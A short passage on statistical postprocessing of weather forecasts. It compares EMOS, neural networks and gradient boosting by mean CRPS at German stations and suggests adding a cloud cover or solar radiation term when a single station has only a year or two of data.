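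For a weather service with years of data from hundreds of stations, these are weak reasons to stay with EMOS. The best network, trained on nine years of data, gave the lowest mean CRPS at 73.5% of the German stations and took less computation to run than boosting. A service that worries about poor results at a few stations could use boosting there, since boosting fits each station separately and had very few failures.

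With a year or two of data from one station, adding a single term for cloud cover or solar radiation is a sensible compromise. The mean CRPS remains convex after this addition if the model uses the standard-deviation link. The forecaster can compare scores with and without the term on held-out days, separately for clear and cloudy nights.
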